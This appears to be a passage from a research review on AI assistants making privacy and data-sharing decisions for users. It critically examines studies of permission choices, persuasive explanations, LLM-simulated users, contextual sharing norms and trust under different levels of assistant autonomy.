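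| Participant's first choice | Cases | Then agreed with the model | Still disagreed | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 326 | 60% | 31% | 10% |
| Allow once | 65 | 65% | 25% | 11% |
| Deny | 220 | 27% | 64% | 9% |
| All | 611 | 49% | 42% | 9% |

People were much more willing to accept a refusal after first allowing access than to accept an approval after first refusing it. Groschupp and colleagues take this as a sign that users can accept an assistant that leans towards caution. They may be right, but refusals had no consequences for participants in the study. On a real phone, a refusal could stop a photo from uploading, and users might then be less pleased with a cautious assistant.

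The reasons participants gave suggest that some of them had learned something. When participants first denied access and then accepted the model's approval, they most often said that the model had considered how the app works. When they stuck to their refusal, they most often said that the model had ignored their personal preferences, even though it had their stated preferences.

### Does agreement mean the model was right?

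The researchers used the feedback to calculate an adjusted score for each kind of request. For requests without a scenario, GPT-4o and the participant had agreed in 70.98% of cases, leaving 29.02% in which they had not. The researchers had feedback on 195 of these disagreements, and in 107 of them, or 54.87%, the participant sided with the model. They assumed that the same share would hold for all the disagreements and added it to the original agreement:

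70.98 + 29.02 × 0.5487 = 86.90

On this basis, the model was "correct" in 86.9% of cases. That is a big assumption, because 195 cases stand in for about 3,000. A more serious problem is that the score can only go up, because every original match stays in the total and each disagreement that the participant gives up adds to it. Participants saw no arguments against the decisions on which they and the model had agreed, though some might have changed their minds about those too.

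An assistant that decided by tossing a coin would match anyone's choices about half the time. If its reasons were as convincing as GPT-4o's, this effect would raise its adjusted score to 50 + 50 × 0.5487, or 77.4%, even though it used no information about apps or the user.

The researchers also calculated adjusted scores, which use their baseline in place of the feedback, and these have a different flaw. For sensitive requests, GPT-4o gave the expected answer, a refusal, in 86.5% of cases, but its adjusted score is 93.5%. The extra seven points come from counting the model's answer as a success when it and the participant both allowed a request that the researchers thought a user should deny. The paper's overall success rate of 79% to 99% is based on adjusted scores, so it is better to rely on the unadjusted figures.

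Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate "genuine correctness from mere persuasiveness". One question covered both the decision and the reasons for it, and everyone who gave feedback had read the reasons first. Experiments on other tasks give some idea of how much the reasons could have influenced that feedback.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people science problems that were too hard for them and asked whether an AI's answers were right. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones and, going by the published figures, about 54% of the wrong ones. Those who also read an explanation supporting each answer accepted 75% of the right ones and about 58% of the wrong ones. Those who read arguments for and against each answer accepted 68% of the right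 ones and 47% of the wrong ones. The researchers call one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative". But each group had only 25 people, so the small increase in wrong answers accepted with one-sided explanations could easily be chance.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) offers clearer evidence of persuasion. In that experiment, explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, but reliance increased at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones. On average, people's decisions became no more accurate.

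Explanations can also help people spot errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answers followed 62.5% of the correct ones and recovered from 27.5% of the wrong ones. Adding the AI's explanations raised these figures to 89.2% and 47.5%. Explanations probably helped here because readers can check the steps of a logical argument. Users can check some claims about apps just as easily, such as the claim that Spotify can play music without knowing the listener's location. It is much harder for them to check what a company will do with their contacts, and no fact could determine whether they should allow a discretionary request.

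The gap between 60% and 27% is some evidence that participants did not simply go along with whatever they read. If they had, they would have accepted approvals as readily as refusals. But the model's arguments for refusals may also have been stronger, or people may find it awkward to reject advice to be careful.

People may also approve a decision without having much of a preference. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the response they had rejected. The texts were unfamiliar and participants had no stake in them, so people might be more alert about their own data. Still, the result is a reason not to read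 much into a user's approval when they say "yes" on a screen to the eighth decision in a row.

A fairly simple experiment could measure the effect in the permission study. Researchers could show a random third of participants the model's decision with its reasons, another third the decision alone, and the rest the opposite decision with equally fluent reasons. If people sided with the opposite decision almost as often as with the model's, the 49% would mostly reflect persuasion. Asking again a week later, once participants had forgotten the wording, would also help.

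### Participants' real phone settings

All these decisions were hypothetical. As a check, Groschupp and colleagues invited participants with Android phones to look up the actual permissions of five apps, and 184 did. This gave 472 permissions that the same person had also decided on in the study without a scenario. In 77% of these cases, the participant had chosen "allow" in the study too. The match was closer for the calendar (88%) and photos (87%) than for the microphone (71%) and the camera (64%).

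Participants allowed only 40% of all requests without a scenario, so their answers seem related to how they use their phones. But part of the difference may arise because the phone settings cover only apps people had installed, which they presumably like and trust more than the others.

The comparison also detects mismatches in only one direction. Android doesn't distinguish between a permission the user has denied and one the app has never requested, so the researchers recorded no denials. They found 107 cases where someone refused something in the study that they permit on their phone, but they couldn't detect the reverse. Someone who allowed everything in the study would therefore have matched their phone perfectly.

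It isn't clear which answer to believe in the 107 mismatches. The person may have been stricter in the study than they are in practice, or may have granted the permission years ago and forgotten about it, in which case the study answer might be a better guide to what they want now. Even a perfect match would only have validated the participants' own choices. It wouldn't show how they would react if an assistant changed the settings on their phone.

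### Language models as simulated users

Asking people is slow and expensive, so some researchers give a language model a description of a person and ask it what that person would do. If this worked, developers could test an assistant's privacy decisions on thousands of simulated users before releasing it. An assistant that has to guess what its user would want must make much the same kind of prediction.

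*PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine language models predict individual people's answers about sharing data. It used 200 people from each of five published surveys, including Tran and colleagues' survey on sharing chatbot conversations and Wu, Yang and colleagues' survey on permissions for AI agents. The models predicted 9,400 of these people's answers from different combinations of three kinds of information: demographics such as age and education, previous experience with AI, and stated privacy attitudes.

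The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time. The gap between this and GPT-4o's 70% is smaller than it looks, because the models had to pick the exact answer on a four- or five-point scale, or come within 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Predicting "often" when the person had said "usually" counted as an error. Random guessing on a five-point scale would be right 20% of the time.

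More importantly, the personal information added little. The models averaged about 35% without any information about the person, apparently by guessing what an average user would say, and 38.6% with the person's experience and attitudes. Demographics alone made almost no difference. Flemings and Annavaram report that experience was often a better guide than attitudes, which they attribute to the privacy paradox. But the differences are small and don't always go the same way, as the results for two of the models show.

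| Information about the person | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 35.9% |
| Experience with AI | 39.3% | 37.8% |
| Stated privacy attitudes | 38.6% | 38.0% |
| Experience and attitudes | 40.3% | 39.0% |

With gaps this narrow, it is safer to conclude that neither kind of information helps much than to rank them.

As in the permission study, some people benefited much more than others. Accuracy rose from 33.9% to 42.4% for people with high privacy concern and moderate experience of AI. The models did worst with people who use AI a lot, whatever their level of concern. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that models treat heavy use as a sign of willingness to share, when experienced users may be more careful.

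Larger models did only slightly better. GPT-5.4 reached 39.3% and its much smaller version 38.0%, and giving the model more time to reason changed the result by less than a percentage point. A model newer than GPT-4o might therefore also do little better with a privacy statement that lacks the information needed to predict the person's choices.

A simulation could get individuals wrong and still be right about people in general. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, examined this with 30 tests based on 15 well-known studies of real people. Some tests compare the attitudes of simulated users with those of the original participants, and others compare their behaviour. A third group, which they call coherence, covers the relationships between measures. For example, one test checks whether simulated users reproduce the relationships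 Malhotra and colleagues found between concern, trust, risk and willingness to disclose, with about the same strength.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the twelve models averaged between 50 and 64. Coherence scores had a mean of 59 but a median of 76, because simulations tended either to reproduce a link well or to miss it entirely. GPT-5 scored 97 on the pattern from Malhotra and colleagues when the researchers prompted it to weigh drawbacks against benefits as people do in everyday life. The small model GPT-5 Nano scored 18. One of its simulated users said it ought to care about security but found simple passwords easier. Many real people would probably say the same, so it is hard to tell a broken simulation from a realistic one by reading its responses.

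The behaviour scores are especially easy to misread. They depend on how many times more often simulated users do something, such as disclose a secret, under one condition than under another. A simulation in which the condition makes no difference scores 50, and a score of 100 requires a hundredfold difference. If 70% disclose on a casual website and 50% on a formal one, the score is only about 54, although that would be a substantial effect in a real experiment. The average behaviour score of 56 is therefore not as poor as it sounds, but the formula also gives higher scores to simulations that exaggerate the effect.

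The prompt to weigh costs and benefits improved the scores for behaviour and coherence by about three points each, but worsened the attitude scores by about two points on average. Real people tend to sound more principled in questionnaires than they act, and a simulated user that reasons its way to a compromise no longer gives those principled answers. A developer would have to decide in advance whether to simulate what users say or what they do.

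Li and colleagues recommend using simulated users to think of problems that real users might have, but advise against using them to estimate how many people would react in a certain way. Newer and larger models were not reliably better, and GPT-4.1 scored ten points below its smaller version. The models' training data may also have included these studies, since the researchers chose tests from widely cited work. A simulated user that reproduces a famous correlation could be repeating published findings, and might do worse on a question nobody has asked people yet, such as whether they would mind an agent giving their address to a buyer.

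## How much do privacy choices depend on the situation and its perceived risk?

Privacy statements may have helped so little because people want different things in different situations. Someone might let an assistant share their taste in films without asking, but want to be asked before it sends anyone a scan of their passport. Studies that vary the situation find large differences, especially between types of data and between recipients. But people also judge the same situation differently. In the one dataset that allows a rough comparison, differences between people accounted for about twice as much of the variation as differences between situations, and most of the variation came from neither alone.

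Researchers have mostly studied indirectly how risky people think a situation is. They vary something that should make a disclosure riskier, such as the type of data or whether a message names somebody, and record what people choose. If people share less, perceived risk is a likely reason, though they could also be doing so out of politeness.

### What people would let an agent share

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, a vignette study, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a website where people trained an imaginary personal assistant. They recruited 205 participants in the US through Prolific and dropped two whose answers were invalid. Each participant answered 20 permission questions from a pool covering eight areas of life. In one question, the user asks for last year's tax details, and the assistant needs permission to give a tax program the user's Social Security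 number. For each piece of data, participants could choose to always share it, share it but be asked next time, withhold it but be asked next time, or never share it.

| Domain | Always share | Never share |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% |
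| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% |
| All | 33.8% | 10.7% |

The order is roughly as expected, except perhaps that people gave standing permission more readily for health than for shopping. A little over half of all answers were neither "always" nor "never", so participants most often wanted the assistant to check with them again.

In some domains, answers differed widely between tools. In entertainment, 68.3% of answers for Apple Music were "always share", compared with 34.4% for a web browsing tool. In travel, the figure was 43.9% for a calendar and 17.8% for a cloud drive, probably because the drive held documents such as passport scans and visa records. The two finance tools, for banking and taxes, differed by only about two percentage points.

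Participants who didn't choose "always" usually still shared. For the cloud drive in travel, another 56.3% of answers were "share but ask next time", so participants shared the documents in 74% of cases. For Apple Music, the total was 98.5%. The gap between the two tools was therefore 24 points for sharing at all, but 50 points for choosing "always".

Participants also named the domains that worried them most, and Wu and colleagues report that people gave fewer standing permissions in those domains. The average was 29.2%, compared with 33.8% where people had not marked the domain as concerning, but the pattern held in only four of the eight domains. In travel, the rate was much lower among people who were worried (20.3% versus 36.0%), while in finance it was nearly the same and in entertainment it was slightly higher. Part of the overall difference may arise because people more often worry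 about domains where everyone is careful.

All these figures come from people whom the researchers had deliberately prompted to think about privacy. Participants first answered questions about their privacy attitudes, and every permission question included a warning that the agent or its tools might collect unnecessary data. Earlier research suggests that such questions make people more cautious, so people might give standing permission more often in everyday use. They might also give it less often, since no real passport was at stake in the study.

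### Data the task needs, and data people think it needs

In five of the 20 questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need. This let the researchers count both over-permissioning (allowing access to unneeded data) and under-permissioning (withholding needed data), based on their own list of what each tool requires.

Nearly everyone made both kinds of error. Only 3.0% of participants never over-permissioned, and 8.9% never under-permissioned. Nobody gave the appropriate answer for every piece of data, and only 18.7% were right at least 90% of the time. Over-permissioning was more common, and 90% of participants did it for at least 15.4% of requests. That 15.4% is probably a share of only the requests for unnecessary data, because if it were a share of all requests, at most 10% of participants could have been right at least 90% of the time.

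The type of error people made depended on the data. They over-permissioned the name of a Slack workspace, which sounds harmless and technical, in 88.9% of cases. They under-permissioned Social Security numbers in 46.3% of cases and withheld a child's name in 65.1%. Some of these refusals were probably deliberate. Wu and colleagues note that a made-up name for the child would sometimes have worked just as well, so a refusal counted as an error may have been the better choice.

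Participants had also selected the data they thought the assistant would need. The researchers could therefore compare real need with perceived need.

| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | Always share | Share once | Withhold once | Never share | Shared in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 41.8% | 47.1% | 4.9% | 6.1% | 88.9% |
| Yes | No | 31.1% | 36.0% | 15.2% | 17.7% | 67.1% |
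| No | Yes | 30.2% | 48.2% | 12.0% | 9.5% | 78.4% |
| No | No | 16.6% | 21.0% | 21.1% | 41.4% | 37.6% |

When participants mistakenly thought unnecessary data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time, close to the 89% for data the task really needed. When they recognised that the data was unnecessary, they shared it 38% of the time. Perceived need made a difference of about 41 points for unnecessary data and 22 points for necessary data. An agent, or a dishonest tool connected to it, could exploit this by making a request sound routine. The reminder that tools might ask for too much evidently didn't stop participants from sharing unnecessary data.

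But these beliefs weren't randomly assigned. People may find it easier to believe that a task needs their data when the data seems harmless, in which case low perceived risk would explain both the belief and the sharing. An experiment could test whether the belief itself affects sharing by telling half the participants that a tool needs a certain item and the other half that it doesn't.

Mistaken beliefs can't explain the 38% of cases in which participants correctly judged the data unnecessary but shared it anyway. In 17% of cases, they gave permanent permission. Perhaps they saw no harm in sharing the data, or gave later questions less thought than earlier ones.

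Wu and colleagues also conclude that people become less willing to grant permissions when an agent makes mistakes. Their evidence is that 25.6% of participants never chose "always share" in the questions with unnecessary data, compared with 17.2% in the other questions. However, only five questions included unnecessary data and fifteen didn't, so the difference could simply reflect fewer chances to choose "always share". The number of questions can't explain why the share of participants who never chose "never share" fell from 32% to 21.2% when unnecessary data appeared, since fewer questions would have raised it. Many people evidently noticed the unnecessary data and refused to share it, but this doesn't show that they lost confidence in the agent.

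### Disagreement about what is necessary

Even careful raters often disagree about whether a task needs a piece of data. Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2024) found this in *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* when they tried to establish which fields various online forms require. The researchers, from Google and Google DeepMind, needed the answers to score assistants they were building to fill in such forms and share only what the norms of the situation allow.

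Eight raters judged whether each of 51 types of personal data was necessary for each of 14 forms, such as a bank account application or a newsletter subscription. They were asked to judge by what people in general would expect rather than their own preferences. The researchers counted a field as necessary only if no rater disagreed. They classed 50 combinations as necessary, 460 as unnecessary and 232 as uncertain. These add up to 742 instead of the expected 714, so there is an error somewhere, but nearly a third were uncertain with either total. Where laws or regulations settled the question, the researchers used those instead, which still left 185 combinations uncertain, or about a quarter.

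A rule that lets one rater in eight block agreement will produce many unsure cases. A majority vote would have produced fewer, but only by hiding the disagreement. The researchers sensibly let the assistant fill in a field, leave it blank or ask the user, and counted asking as correct when the raters were unsure. The best version had to describe the recipient, the type of data and the other parameters of contextual integrity before deciding. Where the raters had agreed, it filled in about 87% of necessary fields correctly and leaked data in about 1% of the fields it should have left blank.

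The disagreement also makes the over-permissioning figures less reliable. Wu's team decided what data each tool needed, and eight outside raters might have disagreed about much of that list. Some participants who "took unnecessary data for necessary" may have had a different but reasonable view of the task.

### Privacy attitudes, trust and prediction

General attitudes mattered less than the situation, and not always in the expected way. Wu and colleagues had participants rate their privacy consciousness, their trust in AI tools and their familiarity with them, each on a four-level scale. Those with higher privacy consciousness chose "never share" more often. People at the medium levels shared more overall than people at the high levels, but chose "always share" less often. They seem to have preferred sharing case by case. A single score for privacy consciousness would therefore mispredict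 who gives standing permission. People with more trust in AI tended to choose "always share" more, but the researchers say trust did not strongly affect permissions overall. People more familiar with AI also gave more standing permissions.

The researchers then tried to predict individual decisions, using only the answers "always" and "never". This left 7,563 decisions from 181 participants, and 69.3% of those decisions were "always share". Their program first uses collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations, to find people who made decisions similar to a participant's and predict that the participant will choose as they did. It then adds the most confident of these predictions to a description of the participant, covering their age group, education, gender, experience with AI, privacy attitudes and earlier decisions. Finally, a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini,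 uses this description to predict the answer to a new request, with a confidence score. The researchers always tested the program on questions they had held back.

| Method | Decisions covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "share" | 100% | 69.3% |
| Combined program, no earlier decisions | 100% | 66.9% |
| Combined program, decisions from 1–4 questions | 100% | 77.7% |
| Combined program, all available decisions | 100% | 85.1% |
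| Combined program, confident predictions only | 25.9% | 94.4% |
| Collaborative filtering, confident predictions only | 27.3% | 95.8% |

Without earlier decisions, the program was less accurate than one that always shares. It caught about 69% of refusals, all of which always sharing would miss, but it also refused about a third of what people would always share. A few answers from the person improved it by nearly 11 points. This fits the smart home survey's finding that earlier decisions predict new ones better than attitudes do.

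The 94.4% in the paper's abstract applies only to the confident predictions, which cover about a quarter of these decisions. The decisions already exclude every answer in which the person wanted to be asked again, which was more than half of them, so the confident predictions cover roughly one in nine of all answers. For the others, the assistant would have to ask or accept more errors. If it had acted on all its predictions, it would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the participant had said "never".

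The program's accuracy also varied widely between participants. It was right 69.7% of the time for the least predictable fifth and 97.6% of the time for the most predictable fifth. One participant was generally willing to share in smart home, travel and health, but tended to refuse in social, finance and shopping. The program was right about this person only 49.0% of the time, perhaps because it used willingness to share in some domains to predict willingness in the others. Neither trust in AI nor privacy concern differed significantly between the least and most predictable fifths, so a company could not use either to predict whom its assistant will misjudge.

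### How much a message reveals

A permission covers a type of data, but a message can reveal the same fact in many ways. *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how comfortable people are with different versions of a message. The study used 61 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a collection of situations in which sharing would violate a privacy norm. For each scenario, a language model wrote nine messages, one for each combination of three levels of detail and three levels of identifiability. Each of the 169 US participants judged about ten scenarios, saying whether they would be comfortable with each message (yes or no).

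In one scenario, someone messages a mutual friend about Emily, who has survived violence by a partner and is building a new routine. The vaguest version reads, "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." A more identifiable version uses the phrase "our close friend", from which the recipient could work out who she is, and the most identifiable gives Emily's name. A more detailed version adds that she jogs in the morning, attends a support meeting and has had her first therapy session. The most detailed version also names the support centre and says that she jogs at the park. Together with her name, these details could tell a violent former partner where to find her.

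In *CIDER*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) later reported the acceptance rates across 60 of the scenarios. The paper appears to use the same 169 participants, so it isn't an independent replication.

| Level of detail | Not identifiable | Partially identifiable | Fully identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 73.8% | 56.9% | 36.7% |
| Moderately detailed | 67.6% | 51.0% | 33.3% |
| Very detailed | 55.9% | 44.4% | 29.2% |

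Identifying the person in a message reduced participants' comfort more than adding detail did. Participants accepted a very detailed message about an unidentified person more often than a vague one about a named person. Detail made less difference when the message named someone, perhaps because so many participants rejected even the vague messages that did so.

In the 2025 analysis, participants rejected all nine messages in 13% of cases and accepted all nine in 15%. In the other 72%, they accepted some and rejected others, even though every scenario breaks a norm. An assistant that can only share or withhold would miss most of this variation, and one that followed the norm strictly would have blocked many messages people were comfortable with. Participants also saw the details and identifiers in each message highlighted, which makes the judgment easier than in real use, where people often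 overlook what an assistant's draft reveals.

### Who shares, and whether an AI does it

Guo and colleagues also randomly assigned each participant to imagine being the sender, the subject or the recipient, and to see messages sent either by a person or by that person's AI assistant. Both assignments stayed the same throughout. In Emily's case, the sender is her friend, the subject is Emily, and the recipient is the friend who hears the news.

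Based on earlier research, the team expected the subject of a message to be the most protective, but whether someone was the sender, recipient or subject made no significant difference to acceptance overall. When the message was about a third party, recipients minded identifiers less than senders did, while subjects and senders reacted much alike. When senders wrote about themselves, recipients minded detail less than senders did. The similarity between subjects and senders is an average across people, so it doesn't mean that a particular sender would know what the subject wants.

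Using an AI assistant didn't significantly lower acceptance overall either, but it made people more sensitive to identifiers. This effect was clearest when senders shared their own information. Including the sender's name made no clear difference when senders wrote the message themselves, but when an assistant sent it, the statistical model's coefficients imply that the name cut the odds of acceptance by about 70%. That would lower an acceptance rate of 70% to about 41%. When the information was about others, people already objected to names in messages sent by a human, and objected more when an assistant sent them.

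This may not have been a reaction to AI itself. Participants in the human condition were asked about "sharing the information", while those in the AI condition were asked about an assistant that "automatically shared" it, so the AI group may have disliked losing the chance to check the message. The scenarios about one's own information are also a bit artificial, since someone who writes to a friend on Messenger is identifiable anyway.

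A person's general need for privacy, measured with a twelve-item questionnaire, had no significant effect on acceptance overall. But people with a higher need for privacy objected more strongly when a message identified somebody. The effect of delegating to an AI also depended on whether the message identified somebody. General attitudes to AI did not significantly change how people reacted to an assistant.

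Delegation also made people disagree more. Agreement among senders fell from 0.43 with a human to 0.31 with an AI, on a coefficient where 1 is complete agreement and about 0 is agreement by chance. Among recipients it fell from 0.51 to 0.35. The small drop among subjects, from 0.37 to 0.32, wasn't significant. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that norms for messages between people may be a poor guide to what people want from an assistant.

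### Who receives the information

For most disclosures, the recipient also matters. *Privacy as a Planned Behavior* (Mehdy, Ekstrand and colleagues, 2021), an older survey, compared recipients directly, though participants made their own decisions without an assistant. The 401 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each judged eight of 48 short scenarios. In one, a doctor calls to say that a test for a disease came back positive, and a friend suggests talking to a family member. The scenarios varied in the type of information (health, finance or relationships), the recipient (family, a friend, a colleague or people online) and who had suggested sharing (the "source of trust").

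The recipient mattered most. The paper reports that the odds of sharing were 16.6% higher with family and 12.9% higher with a friend than with people online, with no significant difference for a colleague. Such small changes in odds are hard to reconcile with the model explaining 38% of the variation in people's intentions, so the researchers probably mistook changes in probability for changes in odds. If so, people were about 15 percentage points more willing to share with family than with people online, and 12 points more willing to share with a friend. The type of information mattered less. On the same assumption, compared with relationship information, people were about 5 points more willing to share health information and 3 points less willing to share financial information.

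The source of trust had no significant effect, and Mehdy and colleagues dropped it from the model. Trust may still matter, because this factor only described who gave the advice. People may well share with family because they trust them. The questionnaire included a statement about trusting the recipient to keep a secret, but the researchers removed it because it didn't fit the other items on its scale.

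The survey doesn't show the effect of perceived risk separately. One question about risk was part of the scale for people's attitude to sharing, and another was part of the scale for their sense of control over the information. Both scales predicted the intention to share, so risk probably played a part. The survey also asked about imaginary situations, and people may not act on the intentions they reported.

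### Differences between situations and between people

In the survey, general attitudes to privacy seem to have little effect on willingness to share. Counting both direct and indirect effects in the model of Mehdy and colleagues, someone one standard deviation less worried about privacy than average would be about 2 points more willing to share. Changing the recipient from people online to a family member has roughly eight times that effect. But a short privacy questionnaire captures only a small part of how people differ, and their actual decisions reveal more.

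CIDER allows such a comparison. Guo and colleagues calculated how often two sets of nine answers agree. For the same person in two different contexts, the answers matched for 64% of the messages. For two people in the same context, they matched for 59%. Some of these matches would occur anyway. Given how often participants accepted each of the nine versions, two different people in two different contexts should agree about 54.2% of the time. One can therefore ask how much of the remaining distance to full agreement each factor covers:

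- same person: (0.64 − 0.542) / (1 − 0.542) ≈ 0.21
- same context: (0.59 − 0.542) / (1 − 0.542) ≈ 0.10

By this rough estimate, differences between people account for 21% of the variation within each kind of message, and differences between contexts account for 10%. The other two-thirds or so includes real judgments about particular cases, such as when somebody is open about their friends' health but not their friends' money, as well as carelessness and chance. Nobody judged the same message twice, so it is impossible to separate these.

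The estimate probably understates the role of the situation, because every scenario was chosen because it broke a privacy norm. If the researchers had added ordinary disclosures, such as a patient describing symptoms to a doctor, participants would have agreed with one another on many of them, and their answers would have varied more between contexts. The share attributed to the person may be a little too high, since each participant kept the same role and means of sharing, and some people say yes more readily than others whatever the question.

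The results were similar when GPT-5.4 predicted participants' answers. It was right 61.9% of the time with no information about the person, and 72.5% of the time with that person's answers to six other scenarios. Participants accepted almost exactly half of all messages, so always predicting the same answer would have been right about 50% of the time. Information about the person therefore improved accuracy nearly as much as information about the situation, but even with both, more than a quarter of the predictions were wrong.

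Guo and colleagues also report that, in 68% of cases, these personal predictions were closer to a participant's answers than the average of other participants' answers. The comparison favours the model because the model had to answer yes or no, whereas the average could be a fraction. If 70% of people accept a message, predicting 0.7 for everyone is off by 0.42 on average, while predicting "yes" (counted as 1) is off by only 0.30. Rounding the averages to yes or no first would have been fairer.

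For the everyday requests in the study by Wu and colleagues, the broad domain is a weak predictor of individual answers. The proportion of "always share" answers was 22.2% for finance and 55.6% for entertainment, but if each domain counts equally, differences between domains account for less than 5% of the variation in whether an answer was "always share". The type of data is more informative, partly because it indicates where people will disagree. Judging by the published distribution of answers, about 98% of participants gave the same answer about their music listening history. They split almost evenly on account credentials and employment details.

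Participants largely agreed about medical test results, even though these are sensitive, perhaps because the requests came from health tools, where such data belongs. They disagreed about passports, bank details and Social Security numbers, which a task may need but which can do serious harm if misused. An assistant can't rely on what most people would choose for these. The program also did poorly on some of them, with an accuracy of 59.1% for payment details, compared with 100% for hobbies.

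## What does trust in an assistant depend on, and what does it change?

Matt Robb gave Muse a standing permission but trusted it to check with him anyway. Most people who delegate privacy decisions need some trust like this, because they can't follow everything an assistant does. In an experiment, people trusted an assistant less when it revealed things they wanted to keep private. They trusted it more when it asked for approval only at risky moments than when they had to approve every message, although their secrets were no safer. In surveys, people who trust AI more also tend to want it to do more of a task, but trust is a much weaker predictor of whether they will share personal data.

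### An experiment with real secrets

In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 450 people in the US use an assistant that spoke for them in a group chat. The chat was either a weekly work meeting or a conversation to plan a family trip, and the other two people in it were simulated. Beforehand, participants wrote down ordinary information for the task, such as a travel budget, and three true facts that they wouldn't want their colleagues or relatives to know. The questionnaire gave examples of such facts, including a therapist appointment and credit card debt.

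The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups of 50, which differed in two features of the assistant. One was personalisation, or how much information the assistant had about its user. With full personalisation, it could use everything, including the three secrets, and was not instructed to keep anything private. With privacy-aware personalisation, it received only the ordinary information. With no personalisation, it received neither the ordinary information nor the secrets.

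The other feature was autonomy. With no autonomy, the assistant drafted five messages and the participant had to approve or edit each one. With full autonomy, the assistant sent everything itself and the participant could only watch. With risk-contingent autonomy, the level in between, the assistant sent messages itself unless a separate model detected something sensitive, in which case the assistant waited for approval. This is roughly how Robb assumed Muse would work.

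Every participant with full personalisation had at least one secret appear in the assistant's messages. Human annotators found secrets in 377 of the 750 messages these assistants wrote, or about half. The condition therefore shows how people react to an assistant that ignores their stated preferences, rather than to personalisation in general.

After the chat, participants rated their trust, privacy concern and willingness to use the assistant again on seven-point scales. The table, calculated from the published regression coefficients, shows how much each group's trust and concern differed from those of participants who had full personalisation and approved every message.

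| Measure and personalisation | No autonomy | Risk-contingent autonomy | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, full personalisation | 0 | +0.49 | −0.09 |
| Trust, privacy-aware | +0.88 | +0.65 | +0.86 |
| Trust, no personalisation | +0.97 | +0.87 | +0.65 |
| Concern, full personalisation | 0 | −0.79 | −0.23 |
| Concern, privacy-aware | −1.39 | −1.45 | −1.75 |
| Concern, no personalisation | −2.07 | −1.04 | −1.44 |

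When participants approved every message, withholding the information they had marked as private raised their trust in the assistant by 0.88 points and their willingness to use it by 1.10. Withholding all information had about the same effect on both. The assistant's use of their ordinary information therefore seems to have had little effect on trust.

Risk-contingent autonomy reduced the gap in trust between the privacy-aware assistant and the one that revealed secrets to 0.16 points, from 0.88 when people approved every message. Most of the change came from greater trust in the assistant that revealed secrets. The rest came from slightly lower trust in the privacy-aware one, which could be due to chance.

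The softening is less encouraging for privacy concern. The gap between full and no personalisation shrank partly because people whose assistant had no information about them worried more. Their concern was about one point higher with risk-contingent autonomy than with no autonomy, a difference of roughly three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. Their assistant had no personal information to reveal and never had to stop for approval, but being told that it would watch for sensitive information may have made them think about risks they would otherwise have ignored.

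The evidence for softening is also uneven. Only three of the six results (three outcomes for each of two kinds of personalisation) were statistically significant. When the assistant had full access, full autonomy did not differ significantly from no autonomy on any outcome.

### The role of perceived control

Zhang and colleagues think risk-contingent autonomy raises trust by making people feel in control of their personal information. They examined this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Among people whose assistant had full access, risk-contingent autonomy raised perceived control by 0.48 points on a five-point scale. Each additional point of perceived control was associated with 0.42 points more trust. Multiplying the two gives 0.20, so perceived control could account for about two-fifths of the 0.49-point rise in trust.

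Only the first of these steps is experimental. The researchers randomly assigned autonomy, so it probably caused the difference in perceived control. But they didn't assign perceived control, and participants rated it in the same questionnaire as trust. Trusting the assistant may have made participants feel in control, or a good impression of the chat may have raised both ratings.

The analysis also can't show that risk-contingent autonomy affects trust only through control. The estimated effects through perceived usefulness and through control were both 0.20, with almost the same 95% confidence intervals (−0.01 to 0.42 for usefulness and 0.01 to 0.39 for control). The researchers conclude that risk-contingent autonomy works "exclusively" through control because only the interval for control excludes zero.

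One published figure, for an indirect effect on trust, is probably wrong too. Among people who approved every message, withholding all information raised perceived control by 0.67 points, and each additional point of control was associated with a 0.42-point increase in trust. The indirect effect would therefore be 0.67 × 0.42 = 0.28, but the paper's table gives 0.42, which is only the effect of control on trust. When the researchers repeated the analysis without the participants affected by detector errors, they got an indirect effect of 0.25.

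People felt more in control when the assistant asked them less often, but only when it revealed secrets. In the groups where it had none to reveal, the share who felt in control was highest among those who approved every message, at 86%. The researchers suggest that constant approval may tire people, but five short messages seem too few for that. People may instead feel more in control because an assistant that stops at the right moment seems to understand what they want to keep private.

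### Trust and handing over tasks

The experiment covered one kind of task, but Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life, from booking travel to coping with emotional distress. Each person considered one hypothetical task from each area and rated how much of it they would want an AI system to do, from none (0) to all of it (4). This gave 2,601 ratings.

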